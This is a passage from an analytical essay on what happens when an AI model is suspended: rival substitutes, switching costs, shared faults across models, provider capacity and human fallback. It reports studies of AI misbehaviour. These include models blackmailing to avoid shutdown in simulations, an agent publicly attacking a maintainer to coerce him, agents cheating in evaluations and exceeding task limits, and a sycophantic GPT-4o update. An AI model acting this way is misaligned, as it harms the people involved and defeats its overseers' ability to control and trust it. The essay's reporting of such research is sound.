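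The best rival at the time was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 82.7% to Fable 5's 88.0% on a test of programming through typed commands, according to The Next Web, and cost about half as much. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, and by 12 July the software developer Willison (2026) considered it clearly in Fable's class. If the suspension had lasted another week or two, users would have had a rival that was about as good.

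Anthropic lost more than most of its users did. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and has since recovered. Even after Fable 5 returned, many customers did not choose it. Among companies using the payment firm Ramp, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of July spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, with Fable behind both, according to billing data cited by Willison. Fable's high price was probably one reason.

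Fable 5 was also more restricted when it came back. The new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had got worse, including at basic biology questions. Some users therefore still needed a substitute for part of their work after the suspension ended, somewhat as patients did when alosetron returned only for women with severe symptoms.

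The suspension could be quick because the government had the legal power to order it and Anthropic controlled the computers. Substitutes explain why it did so little damage, but this does not show that they decided the outcome. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials had asked what users would do without the suspended models.

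### A better model that users refused

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o was almost the opposite. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests, was available immediately, and took no effort to switch to. By most of the six conditions, it was an excellent substitute.

Many users hated the replacement. They complained that GPT-5 was cold and curt, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and admitted that the company had underestimated how much its qualities mattered to people. GPT-5 failed the condition of acceptance. Higher scores in mathematics don't help someone who uses a chatbot for company, because what they need from it is conversation.

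OpenAI was simplifying its product line rather than responding to a danger, so this was not a withdrawal by the definition used here. That may be why it reversed its decision so easily. Restoring the model to satisfy upset customers would have been much harder if OpenAI had just called it dangerous.

What made GPT-4o appealing may also have made it dangerous. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused the model to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and three days later it began to undo the change. Families and former users later sued, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions or suicide. If some people loved the model because it agreed with them warmly, a safer substitute was bound to disappoint them, and one that satisfied everybody might still have been dangerous.

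In the April reversal, OpenAI withdrew a single version over a danger, and this caused no comparable protest. That version had been in use for a few days, and users got back the closest possible substitute, the version they'd had the week before.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Some users protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. By then it had given newer models a warmer manner and let users adjust their tone, which made them better substitutes. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates how attached people were, because only paying subscribers could still choose the model. Given ChatGPT's popularity, 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people.

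### How far behind the next-best model is

Fable 5 was easy for its users to replace, partly because other models were nearly as good at most work. The gap between models is sometimes larger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

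If Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5.2, a customer who had been getting 41 good results from every 100 such projects could expect about 21 from either Opus or Astra, a rival's model. On this test, it would therefore make little difference whether Anthropic suspended only Fable 5.2 or everything it sells. That is a little surprising, given the earlier evidence that users of one Claude model tend to move to another. They may stay with Claude because they know it or have built software around it, even where a rival would do equally well.

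These scores can also be used in the earlier rule for when withdrawal is worth it. If Fable's benefit is 41, the substitute's is 21, and everyone can switch without loss, withdrawal is better only if Fable does at least 20 units more harm than the substitute, or about half of Fable's benefit. Any loss from switching would raise this threshold. The threshold is much lower for easier work. With the June programming scores of 88.0 and 82.7, the extra harm would have to exceed only about 6% of Fable's benefit.

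The loss from withdrawing a model depends on what people use it for. Several other models can answer simple questions, write summaries and do routine programming. When only the best model can finish a project, customers are likely to have no good substitute, and these may also be the projects they pay the most for.

The gap looks less serious when compared with recent progress. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The second-best models of November 2026 did about eight times as well. A company that moves to one of them gives up recent gains but is still far ahead of where it was a year ago. That doesn't help much if it has since dismissed the people who used to do the work or promised customers results that only the best model can deliver.

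### Users with more than one model

Michael's remedy was to use several models. If many users already do, suspending one should be easier, because they could shift their work to another model they know.

Fradkin found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models in early 2025. In two programming apps, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Such a mix doesn't show that individual users can easily replace one model with another, because each may use only one. If 60 of an app's 100 users always choose Claude and 40 always choose Gemini, losing Claude would still require 60 people to learn to use a model that is new to them.

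Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of firms use several AI models, but that most still do the bulk of their work with one. They think this is more because firms are trying out new models than because they rely on several in the long term. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's records, also found that when a model suited a group of users early on, many of them stayed with it for a long time.

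Large companies rarely leave a model provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies tend to add providers instead. Even so, OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

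Growth in spending can explain most of that shift. Average spending per company rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years. If a typical company had spent half of the $4.5 million with OpenAI and then spent all of the increase with other providers, OpenAI's share would have dropped to about 32% without any customer leaving. Changes in market share are therefore weak evidence of how easily companies can move existing work, which is what a suspension would require them to do.

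A large discount gives better evidence about how people respond when their options change suddenly. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI cut the price of two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, by at least half on OpenRouter, and for most of that time by 60% and 90%. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that about three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models.

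OpenAI's own models were still the closest substitutes for one another, as the Sonnet models had been, so users switched between companies less readily than this suggests. OpenAI's other models had only about 6% of the traffic at first, but they supplied about 26% of the share that Terra and Luna gained. That is roughly four times what they would have lost if every model had lost share in proportion to its size.

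Most of the other companies also lost share without losing traffic, because total use was growing. Many customers were evidently using the discounted models for extra work rather than moving existing work to them. About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount were still using them in the six days after it ended. Trying another model is clearly easy on a marketplace like this, but the discount doesn't show how many of those customers could have done without their usual model, because none of them had to give it up.

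### Moving prompts, agents and approvals

Estimates of how long it takes to replace a model run from minutes to years.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Installing another model on a classified network | Minutes (estimate) |
| Traffic moving from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter | About two days |
| Moving the Pentagon's classified work off Claude | Just over seven months |
| Certifying a replacement for an existing military system | 12 to 18 months (estimate) |
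| Removing Chinese open models from US companies | Years (estimate) |

Users have to replace more than the model itself, and how much more depends on how they use it. Someone who chats with a model can switch with almost no technical work, by opening a rival's website and typing the same question. They may lose saved conversations and the model's familiar manner, and the GPT-4o protests show that some people mind this very much.

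A developer who has built a model into other software has more work to do to replace it, starting with the prompts. People refine prompts by trial and error until a particular model does what they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words. A coding tool may also be optimised for one model, which Fradkin suggests is one reason demand for Claude held up against cheaper rivals with higher test scores.

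A model is even harder to replace when it runs an agent, because agents act over many steps and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job and gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from mistakes, it finishes about 82% of its jobs. With a substitute model that gets each step right 97% of the time, it finishes about 54%. A company running the agent would see its failures more than double, even though someone asking single questions would barely notice the difference between the two models.

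Developers can recover some of this by rewriting prompts, adding checks and changing how the agent uses its tools. They then have to test the result on real work, which takes time even when the new model is better overall, because it will fail in different places. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that military staff had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and might keep checking for its mistakes while its replacement made new ones. A replacement can therefore be riskier in its first months than its test scores suggest.

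It isn't clear how much of the Pentagon's difficulty came from agents. Kahn described its Claude as more like a chatbot that sat on top of other software and could not launch anything in the real world, but Reuters found developers who were upset about losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Probably most staff used Claude for questions and summaries, and a few had built much more. Switching would have been hardest for those few, and an average across all users would hide their difficulty, as with Vioxx.

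Required approvals add time that engineers cannot reduce. A small software company can change models in an afternoon if its own tests go well, while a classified system has to wait for security reviewers. Getting a second model approved before it is needed would avoid this delay, and DORA requires roughly this of European banks. On OpenRouter, developers can name a fallback model in advance and set the conditions under which software switches to it. A similar arrangement may explain why traffic moved so quickly from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, although *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether software or people had redirected it. GLM-5.2 was also a newer version of the same model, which is the easiest kind of change.

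The longest estimate is for Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned in November 2026 that American companies were widely adopting these models and that removing them later would take years. The chairs wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they had reason to stress how hard removal would be. Seven months was enough for the Pentagon, even though its approval process was much more demanding than that of most companies.

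But the Pentagon was a single buyer under orders, and it knew which supplier it was leaving. Companies choose open models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and both qualities make them harder to give up. A company that has trained a model further on its own data cannot transfer that training to another model, so it would have to repeat the work. If it moved to a closed model, it might also pay far more for each task. The developer could not switch off the copies, so each company would have to find and replace its own, including any inside software it had bought from somebody else.

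## Whether rival models share the same faults and have room for more users

A customer can plan for rewriting prompts and getting approvals, but it can do much less if a rival model has the same fault as the suspended one, or if the rival company lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who switches at once.

### Why models from different companies go wrong alike

AI companies get much of their training text from the same places, mainly the public internet and books. They also train their models in similar ways. A model first learns to predict text, then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which software scores its attempts at tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well. If the scoring is easy to fool, any company's model can learn to fool it. Some developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass on mistakes along with skills.

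*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, run at Stanford University, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a Stanford question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

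Comparing models with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. On the Stanford questions, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, after allowing for accuracy. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by more than 13 points. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5. So rivals good enough to replace a leading model are also more likely than most models to repeat its mistakes.

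Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, and allowed for tempting answers by checking what other models got wrong on each question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared failure, and pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. The researchers judged similarity by how much a file-compression program gained from patterns that two models' texts had in common. When they judged it by meaning alone, the scores barely differed (0.141 and 0.139). A buyer could therefore reduce the overlap in failures by choosing a rival that writes differently, but probably couldn't eliminate it. Some of the overlap may also be harmless, since the score is higher when some questions are simply hard for both models.

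Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so some other model had the correct answer for most of the best model's mistakes, but users had no way of knowing which one.

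Shared errors also matter outside tests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't rely on a rival model to correct the mistake.

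### Misbehaviour in several companies' agents

An authority would be more likely to suspend a model for doing something harmful as an agent than for failing an exam. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulations where each model controlled a company's email, faced being shut down, and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

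Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem went beyond Claude, and according to Fortune (2025) it admitted that one of the set-ups was "extremely contrived". Some models also did much better when the researchers adapted the scenario. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gives blackmail rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the adaptation makes these hard to compare with the other models' rates.

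In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for such behaviour again in 14 models from six developers. It also described a real case in which a maintainer of a programming library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This incident shows that agents can try to coerce people outside a laboratory, though not how common this is.

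There is better evidence on cheating, in which an agent breaks the rules of a task to appear successful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in all but one of 22 leading models. Telling the models not to cheat reduced it but didn't stop it.

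AISI found no clear link between this behaviour and a model's capability, and concluded that each developer's training has a large effect on it. If that is right, rival models can all share a fault that is far worse in some than in others.

### How much rivals differ

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the rates below.

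| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

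The margins of error are wide enough (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5) that the order of the best few models means little. But chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Models from one company can differ as much as models from different companies. A customer using Gemini 3.8 Flash could avoid most of the cheating by switching to another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Models also rank differently depending on the fault. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. A rival that rarely cheats may therefore be a poor substitute for a customer worried about prompt injection.

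Whether users have an acceptable substitute depends largely on how the authority defines the fault. Every model in the table cheats, so users would have none if the authority suspended Grok 4.7 for cheating at all. If it suspended Grok for cheating in half its runs, users could switch to several models that cheat much less often. The FDA could not make that kind of distinction with the coxibs, because nobody could rank them by their risk to the heart.

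Some faults are particular to one model, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Switching to another model then removes the danger, and a narrow suspension is enough. When rivals have the fault to the same degree, users go through the trouble of switching and still face the same danger. Anthropic made a version of this argument against the Fable 5 suspension when it replied that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

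### From a fault in one model to a fault in its rival

When testers find a fault in one model, users seldom know whether the rival has it too. The earlier worked example shows how much this uncertainty matters. After subtracting harm and the switching cost, a user there gets 10 − 4 = 6 by staying and 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 by switching. Suppose that 3 of the original's 4 units of harm come from a newly discovered fault, and let q be the probability that the rival has the same fault. If the rival can take every user, switching is worth

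9 − (1 + 3q) − 1 = 7 − 3q

per user in the first year, compared with 6 for staying. Switching is better only if q is below 1/3. Over two years the limit rises to 1/2, because users pay the switching cost only once.

Suppose that one model in five has a fault of this kind. If faults at different companies are independent, then q, the chance that the rival has the fault given that the first model does, is still 20%. Switching is then worth 6.4, and users should switch. If the companies' methods are so alike that the rival has the fault in 60% of the cases where the first model does, switching is worth only 5.2, and users should stay for now.

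Users would do better to test the rival first. With q at 60%, a reliable and free test would clear the rival 40% of the time. Users would switch and get 7 in those cases, and stay and get 6 in the rest, for an average of 6.4. But the test must not share the fault. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models gives too much credit to those less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. At least part of the checking therefore has to rely on people or on questions with known answers.

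All this assumes that users are better off with the faulty model than with no model. If the fault is so bad that they would be better off with none, finding it in the rival is a reason to suspend the rival too.

### If a leading provider stopped

Anthropic's 40% is a share of companies' spending on language models, not of computing work, and its share of OpenRouter's traffic was much smaller. Still, 40% is a reasonable figure to use for a bad case.

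Suppose that a provider with 40% of all use stops, and that each of the others can handle 10% more work than it does now. The others have 60 points of use between them, so they can absorb 6 of the 40 points. The remaining 34 points, about a third of everything people had been using AI for, would stop. The outcome is much better if a smaller provider stops:

| Provider's share of use | Room at the others | Displaced work they can take |
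|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 90% |
| 20% | 8 points | 40% |
| 40% | 6 points | 15% |

In the earlier example, withdrawal was worthwhile only if the substitute reached about 86% of users. By that standard, the other providers could replace one with 10% of use but not one with 20%. To replace the one with 40%, each would need capacity for two thirds more work than it does now.

The 10% is an assumption, and providers don't seem to publish the real figure. Outages give some idea of what happens when demand shifts suddenly. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2025, searches for DeepSeek rose by 109% and for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). Searching for a rival model takes much less effort than moving a day's work to it, but the increases suggest where people would go first.

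The clearest case of users overloading a rival by switching to it is from March 2026, when many ChatGPT users were trying Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. AIScroll's *Claude Goes Down* cites a rise of more than 60% in Claude's free users. Claude went down on 2 March, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reported that Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand". Most business customers who had connected their own software to Claude were unaffected. Only some of ChatGPT's users had moved, by choice, whereas a suspension of OpenAI would have left all of them needing a substitute.

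On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, shortly before 9:30 in New York, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that people leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, as some users suspected because of the delay. Claude and Grok failed too close together for users leaving one to have overloaded the other. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies had identified no common cause.

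Whatever the cause, having two suppliers didn't help that morning. At 11:29 Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's computing office, reported problems with Claude as well as OpenAI's services. By then the two services' problems had overlapped for at least 46 minutes. Notebookcheck calculates that over 90 days ChatGPT was down for just under 8 hours and Claude for about 13. If their failures had been independent, they would have been down together for only about three minutes. One morning can't establish a link between them, and these were partly slowdowns and errors rather than complete failures, but it is still an assumption that two suppliers fail independently.

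A company also needs more than spare chips to take on new users. OpenAI traced one ChatGPT outage to the system that authorises users' requests, which had too little spare capacity. Repeated attempts to connect made the overload worse. A rush of new users could overload a similar system even at a company with plenty of idle chips.

Providers ration use through rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. If users of a suspended model rushed to a rival, its provider could tighten the limits for free users and keep serving hospitals and large businesses, which would greatly reduce the harm from a shortage. But new customers often start with lower limits than established ones, so these newcomers might wait longest unless the provider made an exception for them.

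### How quickly capacity could grow

*Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. In the example, the remaining providers can do 66 points of work and need to do 100. They would reach 100 in a little over three months if their capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, or in about five months if it grew 2.6-fold.

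Those times assume constant demand, but demand has been growing. If it tripled over the year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, the shortage would last about a year. Fast growth also suggests that companies have little spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, and a company buying computing that fast probably needs most of it for its own customers.

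Suspending an AI model would free chips that could run another model, whereas the Philips recall of breathing machines freed none of the parts ResMed was short of. If the rivals in the example could use half of the stopped provider's chips, they could absorb 26 of the 40 points instead of 6.

The technical obstacles are smaller when companies already rent from the same cloud supplier. Notebookcheck says the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all rent from Microsoft's Azure. But somebody would have to renegotiate the contracts, and adapting a model to a different type of chip takes engineering work. A provider that expected to be back within weeks might also refuse to give up its machines. An authority could shorten the delay by arranging these transfers in advance.

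If the fault affects only one model, the provider can run another of its own models on the same machines. This is probably the quickest remedy, because it doesn't need a new contract or a rival's permission.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

A customer that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep running the model even if its developer closes or is ordered by a government to stop supplying it. This makes open models a useful backup if a provider is lost. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for summaries and routine programming but a great deal for the hardest projects.

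A company that downloads an open model's weights still needs hardware to run them. If thousands of companies switched to open models in the same week, they would compete for the same rented chips as everyone else. Open models are most dependable as a fallback for organisations that already have their own machines and have tested the model on their own work.

Open models may also have more of the fault that users are trying to escape. The four that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, at least four times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Switching to one of the four because Fable cheats would be a regrettable substitution, but switching from Grok 4.7 would still help, since even the worst of them cheated less than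 Grok.

Faults are also harder to correct in open models. When Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, it could apply the filter to every user at once because it ran the model itself. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but each user has to find out about it, test it and install it, and some never will. People who like what the faulty version does can keep it.

### If all the leading models had to stop

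The main objection to relying on rival models is that they may all share the worst faults. If an authority had to suspend every leading model, users could turn only to older models or to other people.

A defender can reply that older models are good enough for most work. Many companies stayed with the cheaper Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was available. A suspension that returned everyone to models from a few months earlier would inconvenience many of these users and be a serious loss for the few whose projects need the newest model. Going back a year would do far more harm to demanding work, judging by the rise in Remote Labor Index scores.

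Older models are safer when the danger is a new ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities that no earlier model could find, but they may be worse when the danger is a tendency such as cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. However, AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect, so an older model that cheats more often could still do less harm.

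Older models can also serve as substitutes only if someone keeps them available. Providers routinely retire them to simplify their products and free up chips, and customers move their prompts and approvals to the new versions. A hospital that stopped using an old model a year ago would have to test it again before trusting it with patients' records, even if the provider could restore it the same day.

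## People as the fallback for a suspended AI system

If neither a rival model nor an older one will do, people have to take over the work. This human fallback is the second half of premise 5. It requires enough people who know how to do the work, and the work has to be slow enough for a person to do.

### How much work depends on AI

Most workers could still do their jobs without AI. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune reported in December, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses were using AI, as were more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

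AI developers depend on AI more heavily. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People there presumably still understand the code, although steering an agent is easier than writing the same code by hand.

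The amount of work AI does can overstate what a company would lose without it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers using AI tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50%, and output closer to finished software by 30%. If they all went back to their old pace, assuming they still could, saved changes would drop to 36% of the current level, but output closer to finished software would drop only to 77%.

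### Too many cases for the staff

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases a day, such as insurance claims or medical scans. A trained person can handle 40, and the organisation still has 50 trained people. If the system is suspended, those 50 people can handle 2,000 cases a day, or 20% of the total. Handling all 10,000 would take 250 people.

The harm depends on which 2,000 cases the staff take. Suppose 1,000 of the day's cases are urgent, and each urgent case left undone causes 100 units of harm, while each of the other 9,000 causes 1 unit if left undone. If the staff take cases at random, they reach only 200 of the urgent ones. If they know which cases are urgent, they can do all of those and 1,000 routine ones.

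Someone has to sort the cases by urgency, which may have been one of the suspended system's jobs. If sorting a case takes a tenth as long as handling it, 25 people can sort all 10,000 cases while the other 25 handle the 1,000 that look most urgent.

| How staff choose cases | Urgent cases handled | Harm from cases left undone |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 87,200 |
| They already know which are urgent | 1,000 | 8,000 |
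| Half the staff sort first, without mistakes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Half the staff sort first, missing one urgent case in five | 800 | 28,800 |

Even the error-prone sorting removes about two thirds of the harm that random selection would leave, so it is worth using half the staff's capacity to decide which cases the other half should handle. Ranking helps much less when many cases are urgent. If 4,000 of the 10,000 cases were urgent, even perfect ranking would leave 2,000 of them undone every day and would cut the harm by only 37% compared with random selection.

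The routine cases would also pile up, with 120,000 waiting after 15 working days. If the AI system then resumed and handled 12,000 cases a day while 10,000 new ones arrived, clearing the backlog would take another 60 working days. Some routine cases would become urgent while waiting, as when a patient waits months for someone to read a scan.

More staff can't help with work that is too fast for people. A bank, for example, has to decide almost instantly whether a card payment looks fraudulent. Without its AI system, the bank would have to use simpler software, such as a rule that blocks unusually large payments, and have people review only the blocked payments.

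### Whether experienced people lose their skill

The figure of 40 cases a day assumes that people still do the work as well as they did before the AI system arrived. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction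 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. But the centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which left room for other patients. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, so it can't rule out that they were simply more rushed.

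On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. The software may have only partly made up for their lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the result. The closest thing to a replication suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The study measured how often a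 doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, people replacing a suspended AI system would be at their worst in the first weeks and then recover. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. And three of the seven inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, too few to show much.

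Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. If other work is similar, staff who take over from an AI system may remember the routine steps but miss unusual cases.

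### Whether beginners acquire the skill

A doctor with 27 years' experience has skills to fall back on, but someone who has always worked with AI may not. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 mostly junior programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

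The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which programmers would need to do if they had to take over code that an AI system had written.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as those without AI, while four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask only about concepts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, cautions that a quiz taken minutes later can't show whether the gap lasts. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding that they hinder learning.

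*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper.

Neither experiment shows what happens over years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find unassisted ability flat or reduced after AI help, but that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' records of AI use cover enough people, but they mostly show workers using skills they already have and give little evidence of whether new ones are forming. A company could therefore have excellent output for years and discover only when the AI is suspended that its newer staff can't do the work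 without it.

An employer could find out before a suspension whether its reserve staff can do the work by testing them without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that enforces no limit on AI help, and checked which of them reached major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI when one has used it to support practice and the other to avoid practising, so an employer choosing reserve staff by their everyday output could not tell them apart. The results suggest that the supervised contests admit the first kind and screen out the second.

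### When the AI suddenly goes away

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

That figure covers only software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their GitHub profile. The chance that one of these developers would publish a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. The researchers found no significant fall in these developers' other activity.

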